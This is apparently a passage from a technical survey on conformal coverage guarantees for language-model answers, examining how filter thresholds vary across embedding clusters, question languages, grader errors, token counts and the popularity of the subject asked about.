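Xin and colleagues also report coverage in a harder setting, where a language model reworded the test questions but not the calibration questions. They pooled 168 clusters from several benchmarks, with K set to 5, 7, 10 and 20. Coverage was at least 85% but below 90% in 78 clusters, and a 95% interval included the target for 67 of these. Coverage was below 85% in another 13 clusters, and none of their intervals included the target. They conclude that sampling variability alone is unlikely to explain these 13.

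The intervals account only for chance variation in the test questions, but chance variation in the calibration questions also shifts each cluster's threshold. With 150 calibration and 150 test questions per cluster, observed coverage would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so about 7% of clusters would fall to 85% or lower by chance alone. With 240 of each, about 3% would. In fact, 13 of the 168 clusters (8%) did. This is somewhat more than chance would produce, since a third of the clusters had fewer than 167 calibration questions and another third had more than 318. The rewording may explain the excess, because it makes the test questions differ systematically from the calibration questions.

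The same calculation applies to another of their measures, the average distance between a cluster's coverage and the 90% target, weighted by cluster size. With 20 clusters, it was 4.6 points on MMLU, 2.9 on HellaSwag and 2.6 on HaluDial. Chance alone would produce up to about 2.8 points. Any unevenness in coverage on HellaSwag and HaluDial was therefore too small for a test of this size to detect. On MMLU, some clusters probably still had too much or too little coverage.

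A direct comparison would need no new model answers. Someone could apply the single threshold to the same test questions, compute coverage in the same clusters and run the shuffle test. If coverage varied no more across the real clusters than across the shuffled ones, the larger sets would have brought no benefit.

#### Rewording a question can move it

A user who rephrases a question may get a different embedding and so a different threshold. Xin and colleagues measured how much rewording changes a question's embedding under the encoder they used for clustering. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. When Qwen3-8B reworded the questions, the average similarity to the original was 0.84 on CosmosQA but only 0.57 on HellaSwag, whose items are longer. Some of the reworded HellaSwag questions may have changed clusters,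 but the number can't be determined from the average similarity.

For the tests with reworded questions, Xin and colleagues clustered a machine-written paraphrase of each calibration and test question. This treats the two sets more similarly, but different phrasings of a question would still get different thresholds if their paraphrases differ.

### Asking the model to label the question

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups by clustering embeddings. They also introduced an alternative, self-annotation, in which the language model answers yes-or-no questions about the prompt and its replies serve as labels. A team might ask, for example, whether the prompt is about a living person or whether the answer is a number.

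Labels assigned by a model avoid some weaknesses of clusters. Each group has a description that people can understand, and a prompt can belong to several groups. The labels can also target properties that plausibly affect errors, such as whether an answer requires an exact date. Unlike benchmark metadata, they are available for any new prompt.

If a model labels prompts by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the prompt concerns a living person, the guarantee applies to the prompts labeled "yes", even if some of those labels are wrong. The same is true of a topic classifier's labels. Changing the labeling model or the wording of the question changes the group, so the system must use the same model and wording for calibration prompts and new prompts. The questions also have to be chosen, and a team that tries 100 of them and keeps the ten with the largest coverage gaps needs fresh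 data to confirm those gaps.

Detommaso and colleagues measured calibration rather than conformal coverage. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. Multicalibration requires this within each of many overlapping groups. Their methods substantially reduced the error and improved the calibration of existing scores, but these improvements don't imply equal coverage across groups under one threshold.

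Two clusters can have different coverage even when confidence scores are perfectly calibrated in both. Suppose a system deletes every answer with confidence below 0.7, and deleted answers count as covered. In cluster A, 50 answers have confidence 0.9 and 50 have confidence 0.5. The system keeps the first 50, of which 5 are wrong, so coverage is 95%. In cluster B, all 100 answers have confidence 0.9. The system keeps all of them, of which 10 are wrong, so coverage is 90%.

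In the conclusion of *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso and colleagues expect further progress from groupings that are both semantically meaningful and correlated with the model's performance. Clustering a general-purpose embedding is meant only to produce semantically meaningful groups, so any correlation with performance has to be checked for each model.

### Using the whole embedding

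A method can let the threshold vary with the embedding itself instead of dividing the embedding space into clusters. Rubashevskii and colleagues vary the threshold this way for claim filtering. They encode each prompt as 768 numbers with multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 and compress these to 32. They then train a small neural network on graded answers to predict how strict the filter must be for each prompt, and use separate answers to calibrate one common factor that scales all the predictions.

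Unlike k-means, which ignores the grades, this network uses them to learn which differences between prompts matter for the model in question. The coverage guarantee still holds because the network is trained on separate answers, but it is only marginal. Overall coverage would reach the target even if the network's predictions were useless, and the theorem does not guarantee uniform coverage across prompts.

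The evidence for more even coverage is therefore experimental, and it relies on named groups. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated on all eight of their categories together and averaged coverage over 100 random splits. The network never received the category labels, which served only to measure the results. At an 80% target, these were the categories with the lowest and highest coverage under a single threshold:

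| Model and category | One threshold | Threshold from the embedding | Separate threshold for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

Averaged over the eight categories, the single threshold missed the target by 3.6 points for Mistral and 6.5 for Gemma. Using the embedding reduced both misses to 0.9. The method of Cherian and colleagues had the category labels but tended to over-cover, and its average misses were larger, at 1.6 and 2.1 points.

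These results are stronger evidence of topic gaps than the selected pair of inventions and landmarks. If the eight categories were random groups of 300 answers, the worst would have coverage of about 77% on average. Mistral's 73% for landmarks is clearly lower, and Gemma's 65% for artworks is far too low to be due to chance. Differences in grading could still explain the gaps. People checked 40 of GPT-4o's labels and mostly agreed with them, but 40 claims across eight categories are too few to show whether GPT-4o grades artworks more harshly than movies.

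The embedding-based filter kept slightly more claims per answer than the single threshold, averaging 3.73 versus 3.66 with Mistral and 4.82 versus 4.64 with Gemma. With Mistral it removed more claims about landmarks and fewer about inventions, and with Gemma it removed more about artworks and fewer about movies. Both filters are very strict, each deleting more than 80% of the true claims in Mistral's answers. Coverage within a category also varied more between random splits with the embedding, typically by 5 to 6 points compared with 3 to 5.

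Rubashevskii and colleagues found that the choice of encoder made little difference. Across the four they tried, including a MiniLM model, the average miss for Mistral stayed between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The amount of compression and the network design mattered more, with average misses of up to 1.5 and 1.9 points respectively. All of these were below the single threshold's average miss of 3.6 points.

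This was probably a favorable test for embeddings. Prompts about paintings and prompts about cities use different words, so any reasonable encoder can separate them, and the network may in effect have learned the eight categories. The experiment did not measure coverage within a category, such as for famous and obscure landmarks, where prompts may differ only in the landmark's name.

#### Features that are not embeddings

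Conditional Factuality Control, the method of Ye and colleagues, could also use an embedding as its features, but their experiments use the answers' scores. A separate verifier model scores each sampled answer with a loss, which is low if the answer looks right, and the system keeps answers whose loss is below the threshold. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, the features are a constant, the average loss of five sampled answers, and the square of that average. On TriviaQA, the features mark a prompt as hard if the sampled answers disagree strongly or if one of them has a very high loss. The cut point puts about 7.5% of the calibration prompts in the hard group.

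Ye and colleagues measure conditional coverage as the lowest coverage in any group, but they form the groups from the same features. On GSM8K, they sort problems into five bins by average loss. At a 95% target, the worst bin had 80% coverage with a single threshold and 88% with their method. The grouping is endogenous, and part of the gap is built in because when all the answers to a problem have high losses, the threshold rejects them all, and an empty set counts as a miss.

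The comparison of features on TriviaQA has a related flaw. It measures coverage on the hard and easy groups defined by the label that Ye and colleagues chose, which favors that label as a feature. At a 70% target, the lowest group coverage was 53% with disagreement as the feature, 57% with the highest loss, and 69% with the hard-or-easy label. None of these results shows whether coverage is more even across subjects or any other property that a user could recognize.

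#### What is lost without named groups

A hospital could check a coverage guarantee for questions about medicines, but it could do little with a guarantee about the 32 numbers that summarize an embedding. If the regression of Gibbs and colleagues used those numbers directly, together with a constant, the guarantee would fix 33 weighted averages of coverage, none of which would correspond to a kind of question that anyone could name. The hospital could not tell whether its own questions were among the well-covered ones, and a patient could not learn why the filter was stricter with one question than with another.

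Auditing also becomes harder. A team can train a classifier on the embeddings to predict which outputs will fail, and this can reveal that coverage is uneven. But the team still needs labels to identify who the failures affect, just as Rubashevskii and colleagues needed categories to demonstrate their improvement.

A team can combine the two by using the embedding to adjust the strictness of the filter for each prompt, then calibrating the adjusted scores separately within a few named groups. Coverage then holds in each named group even if the adjustment is poor, and a good adjustment can make coverage more even inside the groups. The system must be able to label every new question, and each named group needs enough graded answers of its own.

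## The language of the question

Language is easier to explain than an embedding cluster. People know which language they asked a question in, so they can understand a promise that 90% of answers to Swahili questions contain no false claim. A small free program can also detect the language before the model answers. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) combined four such programs, each recognizing between 55 and 196 languages, but the researchers still checked rare labels such as Welsh and Corsican by hand. Vangala and Vangala (2026) note in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* that detection is weaker for languages with little data, which may be the ones that most need their own threshold.

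### Where the label becomes unclear

A label such as "Arabic" includes varieties that differ greatly. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) excluded ten languages, including Arabic, Kurdish and Malay, from one analysis because a web crawl's language codes merged different varieties. As with a topic classifier, the guarantee applies to everything labeled "Arabic" taken together, so coverage for Moroccan Arabic could still fall below the target.

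A single exchange can also involve several languages. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten small open models in six languages. They separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the instruction asking the model whether its answer was correct. Only 61% of the answers that people checked were in the requested language, so a group of questions with answers requested in Hindi may include answers in other languages. Changing only the language of the instruction about correctness shifted calibration error by up to 0.04 for identical answers. A team that groups by question language should therefore keep that instruction the same during calibration and use.

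A model that learned a fact from German websites may still fail when someone asks about it in English. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests for this with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and with translations of those questions. The English group therefore mixes questions about facts that are well recorded in English with questions about facts that are not, and the system usually can't identify which kind it has received.

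### Measurements of coverage by language

Researchers have measured conformal coverage by language mainly on tasks with a fixed list of options, often using the datasets MASSIVE and XNLI. In MASSIVE, the model sorts requests to a voice assistant by intent, such as setting an alarm. In XNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds for 90% coverage on about 250 English examples from each dataset and applied them unchanged to 500 examples in each of twelve languages. These are the results for four of the models, which all return a probability for each option:

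| Model | XNLI: English | XNLI: widely used online | XNLI: less used online | MASSIVE: English | MASSIVE: widely used online | MASSIVE: less used online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| pplx-decider | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Kev-4B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

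The widely used languages are German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, and the less used ones are Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. The XNLI gaps are much too large to be due to chance. They show that the languages' curves F_g(t) have different heights at a shared threshold, but they don't break the conformal guarantee, which applied only to English here. GPT-6 Luna lost less coverage on XNLI partly because its sets were larger in the less used languages, averaging 1.67 of the three options compared with 1.46 in English.

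*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also calibrated on American English and then tested a 95% guarantee for Jev in the 51 other language varieties of MASSIVE. The guarantee held in only eight, all with accuracy at most 1.1 points below English, and failed in the rest, where accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower. Accuracy was therefore a good indicator of where the guarantee would hold, unlike in the claim-filtering results of Noh and colleagues.

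Calibrating one threshold on all languages together is a fairer test. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-6 Luna's answers to 150 MASSIVE requests, each in 51 languages. The study calibrated the threshold on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, over 200 random splits. At a 90% target, coverage was 93% in English, 87% in Swahili, 86% in Javanese and 84% in Khmer, and 16 languages fell below the target.

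This evidence is weaker than it looks. Average coverage was 91%. If every language had that true coverage and its own sample of 150 requests, chance alone would put about 14 languages below 90% and the lowest at about 85%. The languages share the same requests, so their results should vary together, and chance would probably produce a narrower spread. But a firm conclusion would require a paired test or more requests.

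Separate thresholds brought coverage to at least 91% in every language, but made the sets much less useful in some. The share of sets with exactly one intent, which an application could act on without asking a person, fell from 27% to 7% in Swahili and rose from 53% to 56% in English. The average set contained 21.5 of the 59 intents in the worst language, compared with 3.0 in English. Rounding explains part of this, because GPT-6 Luna returns probabilities to two decimals. In one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. Swahili coverage overshot to 95% as a result. With a randomized score, which breaks such ties, separate thresholds widened English's lead in single-intent sets by less.

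Vangala and Vangala found a clearer failure of a pooled threshold, but they used a simple word-frequency classifier instead of a language model. On news in 16 African languages, coverage was 90% overall but 77.5% for Somali. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%, but raised the share of Somali articles the system had to send to a person from 9.5% to 43%. The standard deviation of coverage across random splits was about 3 points with 100 calibration examples per language and about 2 points with 200.

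The evidence for free-form answers is indirect. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that LLaMA3's average calibration error was 23.1% outside English and 4.6% in English, and that the gap between languages persists in open-ended question answering. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) found more invented content in lower-resource languages, particularly Icelandic, than in English. Up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained invented content. Neither result shows what coverage would be after filtering, because a filter might remove the additional errors.

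### Asking the same questions in every language

Somali and English news sites report different stories, so a gap between the two languages may come from the subject matter. Mariya (2026) faced the same problem in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*. The Arabic and English benchmarks each had their own threshold and reached their target coverage, but at a 90% target, the sets from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. The exams differed in level and in subject, with dentistry making up 30% of the English questions and anatomy being the largest Arabic subject, so Mariya does not attribute the difference to language.

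Parallel questions remove this confusion, because each language has the same questions in translation and hence the same mix of topics. They also make the comparison more precise. Suppose a team tests 150 questions in English and Swahili under one threshold:

| | Covered in Swahili | Not covered in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in English | 127 | 12 |
| Not covered in English | 3 | 8 |

Coverage is 139/150 = 0.927 in English and 130/150 = 0.867 in Swahili. The difference of 6 points depends only on the 15 questions whose result changed with the language:

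(12 − 3)/150 = 0.06.

Its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 if each language had a separate sample of 150 questions. If language made no difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to favor either language, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time. In a shuffle test on parallel data, a team should swap the language labels within each question instead of shuffling them across questions. All versions of a question should also go together into either the calibration data or the test data, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

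Translation can introduce errors. Reviewers working with Yeom and colleagues checked 144 items from a professionally translated multilingual version of MMLU and found major defects in 38. In 23 of those, the answer options no longer matched the originals. If the team keeps the English answer key, it will count such defects as model failures. XNLI has a similar weakness, because a translation can change how two sentences relate while the label stays the same. Some of the drop in the table for XNLI may therefore come from the test data.

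Yao and colleagues tested whether translation alone explains English's advantage by using requests translated into English instead of out of it. Native speakers had written the 622 requests in 16 African languages, and people had translated them. The researchers measured the share of requests that an application would handle automatically because the model's confidence was at least 0.9. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both versions, this share was 25 to 33 percentage points higher for the English translations, depending on the model. Translation out of English therefore does not fully explain the lower confidence in other languages, although this test did not measure conformal coverage.

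A perfect translation preserves a question's content, but the model may still find the question harder in another language. Grimbly (2026) examined this in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, using parallel exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. When Grimbly instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were also less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level.

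A team can set a separate threshold for Swahili without knowing why it is needed, since the threshold works whatever the cause. The cause matters if the team wants to replace language with a measure of difficulty, which would have to capture how hard the question is for the model in the language it was asked in.

### A grader that makes more mistakes in one language

Suppose true coverage is 0.90 in both English and Hindi. The automatic grader makes no mistakes in English but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs in Hindi. Out of 1,000 Hindi outputs, 900 are right and the grader accepts 855 of them, so measured coverage is

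0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Hindi appears undercovered by 4.5 points, although the system is equally reliable in both languages. Calibrating Hindi separately until measured coverage reaches 0.90 would raise true coverage to 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. With candidate sets, a 96% target would be impossible to meet, because measured coverage could not exceed 95% even if every set contained a right answer.

A grader can also hide a real gap by accepting wrong outputs. If it rejects a share r of correct outputs and accepts a share a of wrong ones, measured coverage m and true coverage c satisfy

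m = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a.

With c = 0.80, r = 0 and a = 0.5, measured coverage is 0.90, so a language with twice the promised error rate appears to meet the coverage target.

Yeom and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human ratings and found it too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. On one set of short free-text answers, the judge marked about the same share correct as the human raters did in English and Korean, but 11 points less in Chinese and 14 points less in Hindi. These figures are rough because there were only about 50 answers per language. On the multiple-choice questions, the judge accepted 66% of answers, while the human reviewers accepted 38%. Using the judge's labels would have shrunk the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

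Overall agreement with people can hide such differences. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small model as a judge and found similar accuracy in English (0.815) and Hindi (0.835). But the judge's score for susceptibility to wordiness was 0.075 in English and 0.25 in Hindi, though each language had only ten reference answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource work. It found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and often relied on only one.

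If people check a sample of grades in each language, the team can estimate r and a and solve for true coverage:

c = (m − a)/(1 − r − a).

In the Hindi example, this gives 0.855/0.95 = 0.90. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 correct outputs and r near 5%, the 95% interval for r extends about 4 points either way, which is almost as wide as the gap the team is trying to explain. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 450 correct outputs.

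Another check avoids using the judge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) separately analyzes ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year, about 18% of the benchmark, because a simple program can extract the year and compare it with the reference. A team could measure coverage on such questions in each language. If a gap found with the judge disappears when the program regrades the same outputs, the judge probably caused the gap. The program must recognize local numerals and calendars.

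### Confidence scores that depend on the number of tokens

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. This matters for any confidence score that multiplies token probabilities. Suppose every token in a claim has probability 0.95, and the claim takes 4 tokens in English and 10 in Amharic. The scores are then

0.95⁴ = 0.81 in English and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 in Amharic.

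At a threshold of 0.70, the filter keeps the English version and deletes the Amharic one. False claims in Amharic also get lower scores, so a claim filter would tend to have higher coverage and lower retention in Amharic. In a system that returns candidate answers, coverage in Amharic would drop instead, because correct answers would fall below the threshold.

The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls ad hoc. In the example, both versions then score 0.95. But averaging can also create a gap where none existed. Suppose the model gives a name a probability of 0.60 in both English and Amharic. The name takes one token in English and ten in Amharic, and once the model has produced the first Amharic token, the other nine are certain. The averaged score is then 0.60 in English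 and 0.60^(1/10) = 0.95 in Amharic, so a false name could pass the filter in Amharic but not in English. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so comparing it across languages carries the same risk.

This mechanism can't explain the gaps that Yao et al. and Šuppa and Kopčan found, because the answer options stayed in English whatever the language of the request. Tokenization could still make the request harder to understand. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word across African languages, for ten models and five subjects. More tokens went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons. Languages with little training text also tend to need more tokens per word, so these results can't separate the effects of the two.

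A team can check whether tokenization is a plausible cause by counting tokens on parallel text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) uses this design because the meaning is the same in every language, so differences in the counts come from the language, its script and the tokenizer. The team can then keep the same answers and grades, switch to a score that uses no token probabilities, such as the share of resampled answers that contain the claim, and recalibrate the threshold before recomputing coverage. If the gap between languages disappears, the original score was probably responsible, and changing it may be less work than collecting graded answers for every language.

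## Popularity of the person or thing asked about

Two questions in the same language, on the same topic and with almost identical wording can be about people of very different fame, such as Marie Curie and an obscure chemist. Grouping questions by popularity, meaning roughly how much people read or write about the subject, would separate these two.

### Why obscure subjects might lose coverage

A model learns facts from text, and a fact about an obscure person may appear in only a few documents. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that accuracy rises with the number of training documents that support the answer. Two datasets from 2023 made popularity a standard variable in tests of factual accuracy. PopQA has about 14,000 short questions and measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. FActScore provides a method for checking biographies claim by claim and a set of 183 people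 to apply it to, chosen partly by page views and by how often they appear in a large body of text.

Coverage falls only if enough of the additional errors pass the filter. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposed law under which errors increase steadily as popularity falls, but confidence does not fall in proportion. Many of these errors could therefore pass the filter's threshold.

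Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied where the misplaced confidence comes from. They asked six models, all now old, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was wrong, its answer was better known than the right one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the dataset. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a minor film may name a more famous director. The models were also generally more confident in wrong answers that were popular or often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the film, song or player in the question.

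A set of candidate answers may not include the right one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that models gave with a probability of at least 0.95. In these cases on PopQA, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 with Mistral-7B and 16 with Qwen-8B. Resampling would rarely produce an answer ranked that low, so a separate threshold for obscure subjects could not restore coverage.

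### From a question to a number

Benchmarks usually start with a known subject. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, selected 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models from Wikidata, read their page views and then asked models about them. A deployed system starts with a question and has to work in the other direction:

1. Find the name of the subject in the question.
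2. Match the name to a record, such as a Wikipedia article.
3. Read a popularity count for that record.
4. Use the count as a numerical feature or assign the question to a group.

Matching names to Wikipedia titles is least reliable for obscure subjects, the ones the grouping is meant to protect. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, tested systems that do this using a passage containing the name and an accompanying picture. Across five Asian languages, a leading model matched 81% of names correctly overall, but only about 43% for the least-viewed 5% of subjects. English names may be easier to match, although a short question provides less context than a passage with a picture.

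Namesakes cause some of these errors. Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 non-unique names among the 40,914 rivers with English Wikipedia articles, including eight rivers named Colorado River. They also found that namesakes were more common among less popular subjects. If a system matches an obscure chemist to a famous namesake, it will probably apply too loose a threshold. As with a topic classifier, the team should run the same matcher on its calibration questions. The guarantee then applies to the group the matcher labels as famous.

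Questions without a match need at least one separate group, and preferably two. One would contain questions with no subject to match, such as arithmetic problems. The other would contain questions whose subject is unrecorded, such as a question about a village that is missing from the data, because such subjects are probably very obscure. Questions of the second kind could be common, since fewer than 10% of the rivers in Wikidata have an English Wikipedia article.

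#### Which count to use

Teams can measure popularity by counting page views, incoming links, edits, Wikidata statements or the Wikipedia language editions that have an article. The number of Wikidata properties, the most useful label in the biographies Liu and Wu used, is a similar measure. Counts in the training text would be closest to the proposed mechanism, but developers rarely publish that text, and a count of a name includes everyone and everything that shares it.

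Pengpun and colleagues compared 15 of these measures and found that, on average, only 37% of the subjects in the lowest 5% by one measure were also in the lowest 5% by another. The leading model's accuracy was 37.7 points below average for the least-viewed subjects and 37.0 points below for those with the fewest Wikidata statements. A team that used only page views could therefore miss many subjects on which the model fails.

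#### Where to cut

*TailNLG* (2026) notes that obscure, or "long-tail", entities have no widely accepted definition. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) divides subjects at 1,000 and 100,000 average monthly page views over three years, while *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides them at 20 and 50 Wikidata statements, which puts 62% of its subjects in the lowest group and 5% in the highest.

Braslavski and colleagues choose cut points so that each of three tiers receives a third of all page views. The top tier for rivers has only 81 members, or 0.2% of the total, so a calibration set of 1,000 randomly chosen rivers would contain about two from this tier. But if people ask about rivers in proportion to page views, a random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 333 from each tier. A team should therefore base its cut points on the questions it expects to receive, and choose them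 without looking at the calibration grades.

### The biography experiment

Cherian and colleagues tested whether popularity affects coverage. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each person. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model graded the claims against Wikipedia passages found by keyword search.

The available confidence scores distinguished true from false claims less well than they had on medical questions. In the main results, a biography counts as covered if it has at most three false claims after filtering. This limit is meant to avoid deleting too much text, but it is a much weaker guarantee than allowing no false claims.

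Cherian and colleagues compared a single threshold with one that depended on the person's page views in January 2023. They repeated the experiment 200 times, with 5,890 people for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and measured coverage in five groups separated at 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 views. Coverage varied with popularity when they used the single threshold. The threshold based on page views brought coverage close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about people with many views and fewer about people with few.

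A single threshold also undercovered the least-viewed people in the biographies that Noh and colleagues tested.

The evidence is weakest for the most obscure people. Only 1.5% of the sample, or about 38 people in each test set, had fewer than 100 views. If their true coverage were 0.90, measured coverage in a single run would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Averaging over 200 runs reduces this variation less than it seems to, because all the runs draw on the same 130 or so people.

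Grading against short Wikipedia articles may again account for some of the gap. Braslavski and colleagues found that many rare subjects had articles of only one or two sentences, so they excluded short articles and those that Wikipedia's editors had marked as incomplete. Removing the incomplete articles alone cut the number of available rivers from 40,914 to 17,783. These exclusions make the grading more reliable, but they also remove many of the subjects for which a popularity grouping would matter most.

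Cherian and colleagues also tried lowering the promised probability for each biography, aiming to keep at least 80% of its claims. The stated probabilities closely matched the measured coverage. Lowering the probability preserves more text about an obscure person but gives the reader a weaker promise.

### Newer models and models that search

Questions about obscure subjects could be harder in other ways. *CommonWhy* (2026) controls for this by using the same commonsense rules to build "why" questions about well-known and obscure subjects, so both require the same reasoning. All the language models tested did worse on the obscure subjects.

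The effect still varies between models. *Beyond Questions* tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 subjects from each of three popularity groups. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct in every group. Grouping by popularity may therefore help with one model but only split the calibration data for another.

A model can still be less accurate on unpopular subjects when it can look up documents instead of relying on memory. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that retrieves information to answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy was 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. In a manual review of 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the document collection in 26% of cases, and the search failed to find an available document in another 12%.

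Search programs also have difficulty with rare names. *RPDR* (2026) found that some focus on a common part of a name, such as "John", and retrieve documents about the wrong person. *With Argus Eyes* concludes that retrieval alone doesn't close the gap between common and rare subjects.

Pengpun and colleagues improved accuracy by letting a model reason between repeated searches of Wikipedia. For the 5% of subjects with articles in the fewest languages, accuracy rose from 47.6% with the earlier leading model to 63.9%. Overall accuracy rose from 81.1% to 87.9%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 33.5 points to 24.0.

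These systems searched fixed collections. A live web search can also find a local newspaper or a company's own site, which may narrow the accuracy gap further. Because the results measure accuracy, we can't tell from them how large the coverage gap would be after filtering. For a system that searches, the number of relevant documents it finds may be a better conditioning variable than the subject's fame, and it is available before the model answers.

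### Where popularity misleads

High popularity doesn't guarantee that errors are easy to catch. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on the model's associations with the subject from errors that don't. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Page views of the subject | Correct answers | Errors based on associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
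| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Errors based on associations may look much like correct answers to a confidence score. Suppose that 80% of them survive a filter, compared with 10% of other errors. The share of answers that fail would then be

The weighted sum is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.10 = 0.102 in the lowest group and 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.146 in the highest.

Coverage would be lower for the popular subjects, although the model answers ten times as many of those questions correctly.

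#### Obscure facts about famous people

Page views measure the popularity of a whole subject, but a question usually concerns one fact about it. A model may know a film star's birthplace but invent the name of their first teacher. Ni and colleagues therefore also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer. For films, the median count was 9 when GPT-3.5-Turbo named the right director and 2 when it named the wrong one. The films differed much less in popularity, with articles in a median of 22 languages when the model was right and 18 when it was wrong.

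Across the six models, confidence alone predicted whether an answer was right with 77.1% accuracy. Adding the subject's popularity raised this to 77.9%, and adding the joint count instead raised it to 82.6%. Much of the information popularity gives about short answers is apparently already in the confidence score.

The joint count must use the model's answer, because counting articles that mention the correct answer would be leakage. In a claim filter, each claim can have its own count, so it makes more sense to include the count in the confidence score than to group whole answers by it.

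A joint count also suits questions with several subjects, because a question about whether two celebrities ever met can be obscure even though both are famous. The popularity of the least popular subject is still a reasonable default, since a model that is unfamiliar with one subject can get the answer wrong.

#### Sudden fame and different languages

Page views measure current attention, which may have arisen after the model was trained. Braslavski and colleagues' top tiers by 2024 page views include the Xiaomi SU7, a car that went on sale that year, and Hurricane Beryl, which struck that year. A model whose training text ended in 2023 would have no information about the hurricane.

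A team can avoid this by counting views only up to the end of the training data and putting newer subjects in a separate group. It should also save the counts. If calibration uses page views from January and the deployed system uses the latest month, the same person can get different thresholds only because of the date.

Popularity also depends on which language readers use. The correlation between English and Chinese page views was 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake familiar to Chinese readers could therefore fall in the least popular group when English page views define the groups. The model may have learned about the earthquake from text in either language, so the language of the question doesn't determine which count to use. A team can compute both and check which one better predicts failures.

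### Bins or a logarithm

Page views range from almost none to millions, so a threshold that is linear in the raw count barely distinguishes between obscure people. If the threshold changes by 0.2 between zero and a million views, it changes by only 0.0002 between zero and 1,000. With the logarithm of the count, every tenfold increase has the same effect, so going from 10 views to 1,000 matters as much as going from 10,000 to a million. (Adding one to every count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.)

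The logarithm also gives a more useful guarantee. Suppose views range from one to a million, and the features are a constant and log₁₀ of the views, v. The guarantee then holds for a mix of questions weighted by

6 − log₁₀ v.

Someone with 100 views has a weight of 4, and someone with 100,000 has a weight of 1, so obscure people clearly count more in the average. With raw counts, the weights are 999,900 and 900,000, which are almost equal.

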